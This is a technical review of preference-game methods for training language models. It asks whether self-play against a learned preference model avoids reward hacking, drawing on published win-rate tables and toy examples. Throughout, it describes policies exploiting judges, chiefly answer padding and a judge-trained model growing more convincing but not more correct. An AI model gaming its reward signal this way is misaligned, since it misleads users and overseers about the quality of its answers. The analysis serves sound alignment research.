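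Wu and colleagues published these results for the Mistral model they trained with SPPO:

| Round | Length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,676 | 14.7% | 17.1% | 7.51 |
| 1 | 1,855 | 23.5% | 24.8% | 7.21 |
| 2 | 2,019 | 27.6% | 26.9% | 7.49 |
| 3 | 2,163 | 31.0% | 28.5% | 7.59 |

MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

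Answers grew 29 percent longer. Length explains little of the first round's improvement, since the length-controlled win rate rose almost as much as the raw win rate. Over the next two rounds, the raw rate gained another 7.5 points and the length-controlled rate only 3.7, so correcting for length removes about half of the later improvement.

A side experiment by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they estimated win rates from only the two responses selected for training, instead of all five samples, the third-round policy's responses averaged 1,961 characters, compared with 2,163. Its raw win rate was 2.8 points lower, but its length-controlled win rate was only 0.3 points lower.

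Self-play training with PairRM as the preference model doesn't always make answers much longer. With Llama-3-8B, answers grew by just 9 percent over three rounds, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9 to 38.8 percent.

PairRM rated each round's policy above the previous one for SPPO and for the competing methods DPO and IPO. Other tests did not always show improvement. SPPO's MT-Bench score fell in the first round and recovered by the third. On GSM8k, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy fell between the first and third rounds from 40.3 to 32.3 percent for DPO and from 43.8 to 37.5 percent for IPO. SPPO's accuracy fell only from 43.8 to 42.7 percent, still above its starting point of 41.9 percent.

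Wu and colleagues attribute such losses to an "alignment tax", meaning that training on preferences can reduce a model's general ability. This could happen without the policy exploiting PairRM, if it got worse at skills that the training prompts rarely exercised. The drop for DPO and IPO does show that a policy's win rate under PairRM can rise while its mathematical accuracy falls.

Wu and colleagues also say that SPPO did not over-optimise against PairRM. As evidence, they report that the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.5 to 32.1 percent when PairRM picked the best of 16 answers from the final policy. PairRM could evidently still rank the policy's answers usefully. But if training had added the same padding to all 16 answers, this test would not have detected it.

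The same experiment makes it less clear that IPO's long answers came from a bias in PairRM. When PairRM picked from 16 answers by the untrained Mistral model, its choices averaged 1,529 characters, shorter than the model's usual 1,676, so any bias PairRM has towards longer answers does not appear in every setting.

### The same game with a different preference model

A more direct test keeps the training method fixed and changes P̂. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, list results for Llama-3-8B after three rounds of SPPO and of a related method, GPO:

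| Method and size of P̂ | Type of P̂ | Length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | Bradley-Terry | 2,136 | 42.12% | 40.01% |
| SPPO, 2B | General | 2,498 | 45.61% | 36.06% |
| SPPO, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 1,948 | 40.92% | 42.55% |
| SPPO, 8B | General | 2,385 | 41.64% | 39.45% |
| GPO, 2B | Bradley-Terry | 2,151 | 44.20% | 42.21% |
| GPO, 2B | General | 2,582 | 48.25% | 37.74% |
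| GPO, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 1,969 | 38.56% | 40.37% |
| GPO, 8B | General | 3,249 | 41.54% | 38.98% |

In all four pairs, the general preference model led to longer answers, a higher raw win rate and a lower length-controlled one.

These figures all repeat, to the last digit, those in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both GPO and this general preference model, so the two papers count as one experiment. Both papers label the lengths as tokens, but the unit must be characters, because Zhang and colleagues give 1,959 for the untrained Llama model and Wu and colleagues measured 1,899 characters for the same model.

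The general model describes each response with several numbers instead of one score, and combines the numbers for two responses so that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the result. This lets it represent cyclic preferences. GPO follows SPPO's procedure but replaces the win rate with the log-odds of winning.

Every row in the table comes from self-play, including those with a Bradley-Terry model. The table therefore compares results of the same game under different versions of P̂, and does not show how self-play compares with ordinary RLHF.

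Zhang and colleagues also published the first two rounds, which show how the differences developed. Averaged over the four settings, the general model's results differed from the Bradley-Terry model's by these amounts:

| Round | Length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +142 | +2.9 points | +0.3 points |
| 2 | +227 | +2.8 points | −1.6 points |
| 3 | +628 | +2.8 points | −3.2 points |

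The general model's advantage in raw win rate stayed the same while its answers grew longer relative to the other model's. Its length-controlled win rate was slightly higher than the other model's after one round and clearly lower after three. We would expect this if further training increasingly exploited a preference for length.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, that their model may be better at identifying thorough answers that are helpful, detailed and well written. Its best versions were also more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, scoring 82.3 percent against 74.9 at 2B parameters and 91.9 against 90.6 at 8B. If this explanation is right, the length correction would remove some real quality.

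The MT-Bench results give that explanation little support. MT-Bench does not correct for length, so better long answers should score higher on it, but after three rounds the general model led in only one of the four settings, by 0.07 points.

The general model might also give more extreme probabilities, which would move the policy further in each round. But larger steps alone would not explain why, with SPPO at 8B, the policy trained with the general model gave answers 22 percent longer than the other policy's, even though their raw win rates were nearly equal. The difference in length could also be due to chance, since repeated training runs might have given different lengths.

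The largest jump in average length, from 2,115 to 3,249 characters, came in the third round of GPO at 8B. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, both win rates fell, and the MT-Bench score dropped from 8.13 to 7.54, below the untrained model's 8.03. These declines suggest that training went too far, but a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the third round higher than the second, by 7.1 points on the raw win rate and 2.7 on the length-controlled one. Umer and colleagues report an MT-Bench score of 8.03 for the same setting, so the MT-Bench drop may not be reliable.

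Umer and colleagues attribute the growth to these methods exploiting the GPT-4 Turbo judge's preference for long answers. That preference can help explain the higher raw win rates, but it can't explain why the policies learned to write more, because GPT-4 Turbo took no part in their training. The cause must lie in the training itself, which includes P̂. An 8B general model doesn't always lead to long answers, though, since Umer and colleagues' own method also used one and produced answers of only 1,600 characters.

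### A penalty that raised both the scores and the length

SPPO has no penalty for moving away from the original model. Each round starts from the previous round's policy, so small changes can accumulate. Wu and colleagues say SPPO's update rule keeps the policy from moving too far, but they set its step size, η, to 1,000. With that setting, a response that wins 51 percent of its comparisons has a target probability about 22,000 times its old one, since exp(1,000 × 0.01) ≈ 22,000. Their short training runs don't get close to such targets, so the length of the run probably limited the policy's movement more than the rule did.

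Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, argue that self-play without a penalty tends to over-optimise when the preference model is inaccurate. They repeated SPPO with Mistral and PairRM and continued past the usual three rounds. The third of nine policies performed best, with a length-controlled win rate of 29.2 percent, and performance declined in later rounds.

The decline is consistent with the paper's hypothesis of over-optimisation. But there were only enough prompts for three rounds without repetition, so training on repeated prompts may also have hurt results in later rounds.

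Their remedy adds a penalty λR(π, μ) to SPPO's training loss, where R measures how far the trained policy π is from the reference policy μ, and λ sets the penalty's strength. They tried several distances for R, including reverse KL, which is the KL penalty from earlier sections. Another was forward KL, which swaps the two policies and grows when the trained policy stops giving responses that the reference gives often. They also tried the χ² distance, which Huang and colleagues recommended on theoretical grounds.

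After three rounds with Mistral, the length-controlled win rates were:

| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% |
| χ² | 30.0% |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% |
| Forward and reverse KL together | 35.4% |

The gains were smaller with other starting models. The rate rose from 38.8 to 43.7 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 50.5 to 51.8 percent for Gemma-2-2B. Tang and colleagues also found that the penalised Mistral policy gave more varied answers to the same prompt.

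These results are good evidence that a penalty can help self-play, but the size of the benefit is less certain. Tang and colleagues tuned the penalties and combined the two KL distances to raise the length-controlled win rate, but they ran their SPPO baseline with its default settings. Some of the 6.9-point gain may therefore come from tuning.

The penalised policy also wrote longer answers than SPPO, averaging 2,286 characters compared with 2,163. Strengthening the reverse KL or χ² penalty made answers longer still, even though the reference policy averaged only 1,676 characters. Forward KL shortened answers but also lowered the win rate. So the gain from reverse KL can't have come from keeping answers near their original length. If the penalty did reduce exploitation of PairRM, the reduction did not show up as shorter answers.

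### Confident verdicts on nearly identical answers

An error in P̂ need not favour any particular style. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers with nearly the same meaning, for which they expected PairRM to give win probabilities close to one half. They measured similarity with a separate model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Even when the similarity exceeded 0.9, where 1 means identical, PairRM often gave one answer a much higher win probability than the other.

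SPPO uses these probabilities as training targets, so a confident verdict on two equivalent answers produces a large update with no real improvement behind it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues shrink the target towards one half as the similarity S increases:

corrected win rate = ½ + (1 − S) × (win rate − ½)

With a win rate of 95 percent and a similarity of 0.9, the correction keeps a tenth of the 45-point margin over 50 percent, so the corrected rate is 54.5 percent. The method also adds a term that pushes the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart, to keep them distinguishable.

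Responses with similar wording can still differ in quality, however. Two sets of instructions may be identical except for one wrong quantity, and people would have good reason to strongly prefer the accurate set. The correction would weaken that preference too.

The correction also leaves some equilibria unchanged. The similarity of two answers is the same in either order, so their corrected probabilities still sum to 1, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues use this to show that the corrected game still has an equilibrium. Multiplying a margin by 1 − S changes its size but not its sign, unless the answers are identical, so a response that beats every other under P̂ still does so after the correction. In the carpet example, the equilibrium policy would still always give the padded answer h.

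The correction can still help in a short run, where the size of each update matters. Chen, Zhu and colleagues generated new answers from the published SPPO models and compared them with their own, using the same judge:

| Policy after three rounds | Length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPPO | 2,294 | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Mistral, S-SPPO | 2,326 | 40.3% | 36.1% |
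| Llama-3, SPPO | 2,128 | 46.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3, S-SPPO | 2,287 | 52.2% | 47.5% |

S-SPPO did better on both measures, but its answers were slightly longer, so the similarity correction did not stop answer length from increasing. With Llama-3, the correction alone raised the length-controlled rate by 1.4 points, about half of the total gain.

The table also shows why scores from different papers are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues used another version of the GPT-4 judge and measured a length-controlled win rate of 38.8 percent for the same Llama-3 SPPO model, 6 points lower than in the table. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from Tang and colleagues' best penalty.

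Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tested SPPO's Llama-3 policies on other benchmarks. Between the first and third rounds, MT-Bench scores fell from 8.01 to 7.93 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, fell from 31.0 to 29.8 percent, while AlpacaEval scores rose. The Arena-Hard drop, which the researchers call a "severe performance collapse", could easily be chance, because it is equivalent to six prompts and each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

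### What longer answers can prove

Longer answers do not by themselves prove exploitation. Under IPO, the length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8 percent in the first round to 20.1 percent in the third as answers grew longer. With Tang and colleagues' best penalty, answers also grew, by 610 characters over three rounds, but the length-controlled win rate more than doubled.

The evidence that a policy is exploiting P̂ is stronger when its responses get longer while its length-controlled win rate falls, as in the comparison of Bradley-Terry and general preference models. Even then, the length correction may have removed credit for useful detail. Stable length doesn't rule out exploitation, because a policy could learn to flatter users or sound more certain than it should without writing more.

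Two examples from Wu and colleagues show that longer answers can be hard to judge. In one, a user asks who Roman Brady is in the soap opera *Days of Our Lives*. The untrained model names the actors who played the character, with their dates. The third-round policy repeats this and adds vague praise of the character's "intricate relationships, business ventures, and personal struggles", which is almost all padding.

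In the other, the prompt contains a dialogue and asks for a code of 0, 1 or 2 for the relationship between two people. The untrained model replies with one sentence and no code. The third-round policy writes a long, contradictory paragraph that denies one speaker is related to the other man at all. But it is the only version that gives the required code, and its answer, 2, is correct. A judge that checks for the code would prefer the longer answer, but one that checks the reasoning might not.

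## Why preference games were expected to resist reward hacking, and when they do

Many of the researchers who developed preference games describe reward hacking as a weakness of reward models and then offer the game as an alternative. Readers can easily conclude that the game removes this weakness, even where nobody has claimed that it does.

### What researchers claimed

In their review of earlier research, Munos and colleagues write that optimising directly for preferences, instead of for a learned score, has "the potential to avoid reward hacking". This claim is about learning from preferences in general and doesn't mention the equilibrium. Resistance to reward hacking is also not among the three key properties they list for their own approach, which are the range of preferences a preference model can capture, its lower sensitivity to the training distribution, and the equilibrium's potential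 to suit a diverse population.

Rosset and colleagues argue that training changes the policy until it produces responses unlike those the reward function was trained on, which leaves the reward function "stale" and vulnerable to reward hacking. They present optimising general preferences as a way to address this and other weaknesses. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which re-implements their algorithm, repeats the argument more than two years later.

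But a preference model that developers fit only once can go stale in the same way. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* describes "a reward model or preference dataset fixed in advance" as stale. Avoiding staleness requires a judge that stays accurate on the current policy's responses, and the game doesn't provide one.

Hosseini and colleagues give two explanations of reward hacking. In their introduction, they attribute it to the reward model being "at best an imperfect proxy" for human preferences. When they introduce Best-of-Nash, they write that condensing preference information into a single score "could result in reward hacking". Only the second explanation is a reason to switch to pairwise comparison, because a preference model is also an imperfect proxy. They acknowledge in their limitations section that their methods may inherit the preference model's biases.

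Christoph Dann and Alekh Agarwal, two of the researchers behind SPO, later worked on the pessimistic methods P3O and PRPO. In the paper on these methods, Gupta and colleagues treat both reward models and preference models as unreliable on responses outside their data, which leads to "reward or preference hacking".

### The case for expecting protection

Some reward hacking does come from forcing preferences into a single score. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with a population of three types of people choosing among three responses, X, Y and Z. One type always prefers Y to X, another X to Z, and the third Z to Y. Each type has no opinion on the other two pairs and picks a response from each at random.

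Suppose that a share ⅓ − ε of people prefer Y to X, and that the other two types each have a share of ⅓ + ε/2. Adding up the types gives

P\*(Y ≻ X) = (⅓ − ε) × 1 + (⅔ + ε) × ½ = ⅔ − ε/2

and, in the same way, P\*(X ≻ Z) = P\*(Z ≻ Y) = ⅔ + ε/4. When ε is small, these preferences form a cycle. In a cycle of three, each response's share of the equilibrium is proportional to the margin between the other two, so X and Y get ⅓ + ε/2 each and Z gets ⅓ − ε. These are the figures in the paper.

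A reward model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks responses by their total wins, which are 1 + 3ε/4 for X, 1 for Z and 1 − 3ε/4 for Y. Without a penalty, a policy trained on the scores gives only the top response:

| Prefer Y to X | Prefer X to Z | Prefer Z to Y | Policy trained on scores | Equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 38% | 38% | always X | X 38%, Y 38%, Z 23% |
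| 32% | 34% | 34% | always X | X 34%, Y 34%, Z 32% |
| 34% | 33% | 33% | always Y | X 33%, Y 33%, Z 34% |
| 43% | 28% | 28% | always Y | X 28%, Y 28%, Z 43% |

In the first row, the fitted scores predict that 55 percent of people prefer X to Y, but only 38 percent do. Suppose a policy that always answers Y is trained on these scores and switches to X. Its win rate against the original policy rises from 50 to 55 percent under the reward model but falls to 38 percent among people. This is reward hacking, and it happens without biased votes or a shortage of data. A preference model that learned the three probabilities would not make this error, and no policy could beat the resulting equilibrium policy more than half the time.

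Munos and colleagues think the mixture also suits a diverse population better than a single response would, because each response is the favourite of one type. The policy gives every type's favourite some of the time, but not in proportion to the number of people who favour it. In the first row, 38 percent of people favour Z, but the policy gives it 23 percent of the time. The policy gives each response with a probability equal to the share of people who have no opinion about it.

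In a related argument, Swamy and colleagues consider two options, each preferred by half the raters. A small error in a reward model gives one option the higher score, and the trained policy then chooses it almost every time, leaving half the raters unsatisfied. The preference game has the same weakness. If P̂ gives one option a 50.1 percent chance of beating the other, that option is the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy always chooses it. The equilibrium spreads its probability in the three-type population because the preferences form a cycle, and divided opinion alone would not have this effect.

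A preference game can also stop one error from affecting other comparisons. Suppose that in the carpet example P̂ instead gives the good answer, a, a 55 percent chance of beating each of the others, but wrongly gives the padded answer, h, a 95 percent chance of beating the ordinary answer, b. Then h has 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 total wins and a has 1.10, so fitted scores would put h first, although people prefer a to h nine times in ten. The equilibrium is always to answer a, because a beats both rivals directly. In the original carpet example, the scores did better because they reflected a large lead that the game ignored.

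Even with exactly correct scores, training can favor the less preferred policy if something restricts the choice of policy, as a KL penalty does. In an appendix, Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Suppose the only choices are to give the middle response every time, or to give the lowest two thirds of the time and the highest one third. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, yet it loses 50.5 percent of comparisons with the middle response. The differences are tiny here, but the two measures disagree because an average score counts the size of each lead and a win rate doesn't.

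Training against a fixed opponent can also produce a policy that usually loses to another policy, a problem the game removes. If the three types are equally common and the opponent always answers X, the best reply is always Y, which wins two thirds of the time. But a policy that always answers Z beats Y equally often. A weak opponent also stops being useful for comparing policies once they almost always beat it. In the 2023 experiments, with PaLM 2 as the judge, self-play and the best Nash-MD policy each beat the reference policy 98 percent of the time, but Nash-MD won 59 percent of its direct comparisons with self-play.

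Image generators provide the most encouraging experimental evidence. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied training in which a reward model scores a group of images made for the same prompt. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If the images score nearly the same, the division turns tiny differences into large updates. Scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another.

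Wang and colleagues replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats according to a preference model. This substantially reduced reward hacking. Converting the original reward model's scores into win rates also substantially reduced it, which suggests that some of the benefit came from how training used the model's outputs rather than from a better model.

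Win rates have been called "intrinsically robust to small biases", but their robustness depends on how much the images differ in quality. Suppose four images are equally good, and a judge with a slight bias towards dark images scores them 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704, from lightest to darkest. If pairwise verdicts follow the same order, the win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. GRPO's normalisation turns both the scores and the win rates into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the darkest image gets the same boost either way. Win rates help when one image scores far above the rest, because they limit how far it can stand out.

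However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which reward hacking set in faster with rewards from pairwise preferences than with a judge's verdicts on single answers. The experiment trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems against a weaker judge that stayed fixed.

### Faults that a game leaves in place

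Whether a switch to a preference game helps depends on where the error came from:

| Source of the error | Effect of switching to a preference game |
|---|---|
| A single score cannot represent a cycle | Removes the error, if P̂ learns the cycle |
| The training opponent is fixed and weak | Removes the problem, because the opponent improves too |
| The votes are biased | None, because P̂ learns the bias |
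| The data contain no votes on some kinds of response | None, because P̂ still has to guess |
| P̂ extends a pattern too far | None, because P̂ still decides who wins |

Biased votes are a problem even with unlimited data. Suppose careful readers prefer a to the padded answer h 90 percent of the time, but the raters skim, choose a over h only 45 percent of the time, and also prefer h to b. A preference model that fits the raters' votes perfectly will reproduce the learned probabilities in the original carpet example, and the equilibrium policy will always answer h. A more flexible model will only fit the raters' bias more closely.

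Missing data and bad extrapolation often occur together. People might vote for 100-word answers over 50-word ones because the longer ones include a step that the shorter ones omit. P̂ may then predict that 400-word answers beat 100-word answers, even though nobody has voted on that comparison. If the policy starts producing 400-word answers, its opponent can too, and a policy that goes back to 100 words will lose under P̂.

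Outside the setting of preference games, Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how much a judge's errors can increase through training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning. It then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained to write answers that it would accept. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent. Llama and Gemma judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterward.

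Zhou's judge accepted or rejected one answer at a time, so comparing two answers might have exposed some of the mistakes. Comparison would not help when both answers are wrong, as most answers were here, or when the judge finds the wrong one more convincing.

### Words with more than one meaning

Much of the confusion comes from the word "robust", which researchers use for several different things:

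| Source | Robust to what | Covers errors in the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | Cycles, noisy votes, preferences about whole episodes, compounding errors | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Small biases | Only if differences in quality outweigh them |
| Hosseini and colleagues | The strength of a penalty in one of their algorithms | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Over-optimisation | Yes, against opponents that the data cover well |

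Swamy and colleagues are clear about the scope of their claim. To see why noise is different from a mistaken judge, suppose that a random fraction f of all votes goes to the wrong response. A true probability P then appears in the data as

(1 − f) × P + f × (1 − P)

and every margin shrinks by the factor 1 − 2f. With f = 0.2, answer a's 90 percent chance of beating h looks like 74 percent. As long as f is below one half, no margin changes sign and all shrink in proportion, so the equilibrium stays the same. A bias towards padding affects some pairs and not others, and can reverse them. Noise wasn't a clear advantage for the game in their experiments either, since a method with a reward model learned about as well when they flipped some of the preferences.

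Compounding errors arise when a policy that learned from recordings makes a small mistake, reaches a situation the recordings don't cover, and makes further mistakes there. Swamy and colleagues say ordinary RLHF is as robust to these errors as preference games are. Both methods are robust because they let the policy make its own attempts during training.

They also write that the game lets them "truly eliminate reward models". They mean models that score each response separately, since the comparisons may still come from a learned preference model. Wu and colleagues likewise aim to develop methods "without a reward model", but elsewhere they call PairRM "a small-sized reward model". In the narrow sense, a reward model scores single responses, while in the broad sense it is any learned model that supplies the training signal. Reward hacking requires only a reward model in the broad sense.

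The equilibrium guarantee can cause a similar misunderstanding. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states that the equilibrium policy has a win rate of "at least 50% against any other policy", but this holds only under the preferences that define the game.

The word "preferred" can also overstate a policy's advantage. Munos and colleagues define one policy as preferred to another if it wins at least half the time, which includes a tie.

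The word "adversarial" can also suggest protection. In a preference game, the opponent's objective is to win under P̂. When it answers a with h in the original carpet example, it exploits the judge's flaw, but nothing in the game marks this as a flaw, so training moves the policy towards h.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* by Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), the adversary instead looks for pairs of responses where the average verdict of several preference models may contradict a clear human preference, so that people can check them. One policy writes a response, and another sees it and tries to write an alternative on which the models disagree as much as possible. The responses a and h would be such a pair. Formenti and colleagues warn that disagreement is only a rough guide, because all the models may make the same mistake.

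Kenton and colleagues pit a generator that solves mathematics problems against a critic that tries to persuade the judge that the solutions are wrong. The critic's reward rises as the generator's falls. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent and stayed high for much longer. Rewarding correct answers directly gave an accuracy of 77.3 percent.

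The critic helps because it can point out an error that the judge would have missed, whereas the opponent in a preference game only submits another response. But the critic can also exploit the judge. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its criticism, it learned to write very long criticisms and won on almost every problem. The limit stopped this, though they note it may also keep the critic from fully explaining a real error.

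### When the stronger reading is correct

A preference game does protect against preference-model exploitation if people judge every pair themselves, since there is then no P̂ to exploit. But this could require a very large number of votes. Over three rounds of SPPO, PairRM compared roughly 600,000 pairs of responses (ten pairs per round for each of about 20,000 prompts), more than six times the 92,820 human comparisons that Munos and colleagues used to train their preference model. One vote is also a noisier signal than a predicted probability, so people might need to judge each pair several times.

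Zhou's experiment shows how much the source of the reward matters. With the same algorithm and data, training on the judge's verdicts raised the acceptance rate by 14 points without improving accuracy. Training on whether the answer was correct raised accuracy by about 3 points and left the gap between acceptance and accuracy almost unchanged.

However, people may vote for a persuasive wrong answer over a correct one. Kenton and colleagues cite research in which RLHF led models to write convincing answers with factual flaws. The equilibrium would then match people's preferences but still give them wrong information.

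The stronger reading is also correct if P̂ is accurate on every response that the policy and its opponents can produce. This is realistic when the list of responses is short. Suppose a company's chatbot answers a common question with one of 20 approved replies. Collecting 400 votes on each of the 190 pairs would take 76,000 votes. All 190 estimates would then almost certainly be within 10 percentage points of the truth, so no policy that chooses among the 20 replies could beat the equilibrium policy more than 60 percent of the time when people judge.

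If people prefer one of the 20 replies to each of the others, making it a Condorcet winner, P̂ can be much less accurate. Without a penalty, it only has to give that reply a more than 50% chance of beating each of the other 19. But a chatbot that writes its own text can produce far too many responses for anyone to check this way.

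## Which changes to the game address errors in the preference model

Researchers have proposed several changes to the preference game that might limit the damage from errors in P̂. In the carpet example, P̂ wrongly favors the padded answer h over the good answer a. New players or rules don't change that preference, so only a change to P̂ can reverse it.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, make the players take turns. One policy, the leader, answers the prompt. Another, the follower, sees both the prompt and the leader's answer, and trains to write a reply that P̂ prefers. The leader trains to give answers that hold up against the best reply. Without a KL penalty, its options in the carpet example are:

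| Leader's answer | Follower's best reply | Leader's win rate under P̂ |
|---|---|---|
| a | h | 45% |
| b | a | 30% |
| h | h | 50% |

The leader does best by always answering h, and the same is true of any Condorcet winner under P̂. The leader wins half the time with the Condorcet winner and less often with any other answer, because the follower can then reply with the Condorcet winner.

The main benefit of this game is that the follower can improve an answer the user dislikes. Pásztor and colleagues consider three equally common types of user whose preferences together form a cycle. The follower moves around the cycle, so three answers always include the user's favourite, while three samples from the Nash policy include it only 70 percent of the time. But this benefit depends on P̂ being right about the cycle. In the carpet example, a user who gets b and asks for something better gets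 a. If they ask again, they get h, although nine people in ten prefer a to h.

The leader also doesn't need to randomise. In the cyclic version of the carpet example, where the Nash policy gives h half the time, the leader's worst result is 40 percent with a, 30 percent with b and 40 percent with h. Because a and h tie, the leader can always give the best answer or always give the worst, and a tiny change in P̂ would break the tie.

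Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters, and the follower's answers beat those of Nash-MD in 59 percent of comparisons judged by the researchers' own preference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model, a GPT-4 judge gave the follower a length-controlled win rate of 44.6 percent and the leader 35.0 percent. But on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions, the follower scored 61.9 percent and the leader 71.7. The follower's longer prompt probably explains much of that difference, since it had already lowered the model's score by about 8 points before this training. They list their reliance on a well-specified preference function as a key limitation and say Nash learning shares it.

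### More players

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), each policy competes against several others, in practice its own earlier versions. All players share one preference model, and each player's payoff depends on its average win rate against the others.

Under P̂, h does better than b against every answer, so no player should answer b. With b ruled out, h also does better than a against both remaining answers, winning 55 percent instead of 50 against a, and 50 instead of 45 against h. So with any number of players, the only equilibrium is for all of them to answer h.

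Using several past opponents appears to make training steadier. After three rounds with Gemma-2-9B, the multiplayer method won 52.3 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard. INPO, a two-player method that compares the current policy's own responses, won 48.0 percent, and the untrained model won 45.0 percent. On AlpacaEval, the multiplayer method and INPO differed by only 1.2 points.

Wu, Huang and colleagues also tried giving each player a different fixed reward model, though they have no equilibrium guarantee for this version. Suppose one player's judge is P̂ and another's matches people's preferences exactly. The second player always answers a, but the first still always answers h because its own judge rates h above a. The training method also pulls each policy towards the others, which might dilute an error that only one judge makes, but it doesn't use one judge to correct another.

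### Players who avoid risk

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* changes how a player values its results against an opponent whose responses vary. Suppose one response wins half the time against everything the opponent writes. Another wins 90 percent of the time against half of the opponent's responses and 10 percent of the time against the rest. Both average 50 percent, but a cautious player prefers the first. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is one way to express this caution, because it averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter.

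If the opponent always answers h, its answers don't vary, so the player's choice of risk measure has no effect. Against h, the answers a, b and h win 45, 40 and 50 percent of the time, so always answering h is still an equilibrium.

The framework also allows caution about differences between groups of annotators, which is more promising. Suppose that in the carpet example careful readers have the true preferences, skimmers have those in P̂, and each player counts only its win rate in the group where it is lower. Always answering a then becomes an equilibrium, because h wins only 10 percent of comparisons with a among careful readers. But always answering h remains an equilibrium, because a player who switches to a against an opponent who answers h wins only 45 percent of the time among skimmers.

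One theorem in the paper does apply to mistaken preferences. With a KL penalty, it limits how far the equilibrium can move when the preferences change:

KL(old equilibrium, new equilibrium) ≤ (largest change in any win rate / m)²

Without risk adjustment, m is the strength of the penalty. In the carpet example, the largest difference between P̂ and P\* is 0.45, so a penalty of strength 0.1 gives a limit of about 20. The penalty already caps changes in probability, and this cap gives the same limit without the theorem.

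In the paper's experiments on safety data, the policies trained with caution did better on difficult prompts. A response won only if the judge preferred it and it was safer than the opponent's. On the worst eighth of 100 random prompts (about 12 prompts), the best cautious policy won 37.1 percent of the time, while a comparable ordinary policy won 27.1 percent. The margins given for these figures are about 10 points each, which is about as large as the difference between them.

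### A judge that can change

Gupta and colleagues let the preference model vary. They define a set 𝒫 of all preference models that fit the recorded votes almost as well as P̂. A model p belongs to the set if

loss(p) ≤ loss(P̂) + c

where the loss is the average of −log p(winner ≻ loser) over the votes, and c sets how much worse the fit may be. They choose c large enough for 𝒫 to contain P\*. The pessimistic game is then

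max over π of min over π' of min over p in 𝒫 of p(π ≻ π')

The policy must do as well as possible against the worst opponent, under the least favourable preference model that the data allow.

Whether this helps with h depends on why P̂ is wrong. If nobody has compared a with h, models in 𝒫 can give a any chance of winning, including the true 90 percent. But suppose 20 people have compared them and 11, after skimming, chose h. Those votes are about 270,000 times less likely if a's true chance of winning is 90 percent than if it is 45 percent, so a moderate c would exclude the true rate from 𝒫. Pessimism can protect against missing votes and bad extrapolation, but it does little against biased votes.

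### Why pessimism can favour an untested answer

Suppose that the votes establish that a beats b 70 percent of the time, but include no comparisons with h. The least favourable model can assume that whichever answer the policy gives always loses to h, or that h always loses. It can't change the result when both players give the same answer, which is always a tie. The policy's guaranteed win rates are therefore:

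| Policy | Opponent answers a | Opponent answers b | Opponent answers h | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Always h | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| a and h equally often | 25% | 35% | 25% | 25% |

The equal mixture of a and h is the best available, so the cautious policy gives an untested answer half the time. People would prefer a policy that always answers a in 70 percent of comparisons between the two policies.

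The problem gets worse with more untested answers. If there were nine, the same reasoning would give answer a and each of the nine a probability of 10 percent, because the only sure way to avoid losing to an untested answer is to give it too. Pessimism about a reward model doesn't have this effect, because an untested answer tends to get a low score and the policy avoids it.

Gupta and colleagues solve the problem by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover well. In this example, the opponent can then answer only a or b. In the worst case h loses to both, so giving it any probability adds nothing to the policy's guaranteed win rate. The solution is therefore to always answer a, and the guaranteed win rate rises from 25 to 50 percent.

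### What the restricted game guarantees

In the general result, ε is the largest average difference between any two models in 𝒫 on pairs of responses from the policy that generated the data. C is the coverage limit, which means that when two covered policies play each other, the average squared disagreement between any two models in 𝒫 is at most C times what it is on the data. With C = 4, for example, the covered set includes every policy that gives each response at most twice as often as the data policy does.

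If π̂ solves the restricted game, then against every covered policy π

P\*(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ ½ − 2√(Cε)

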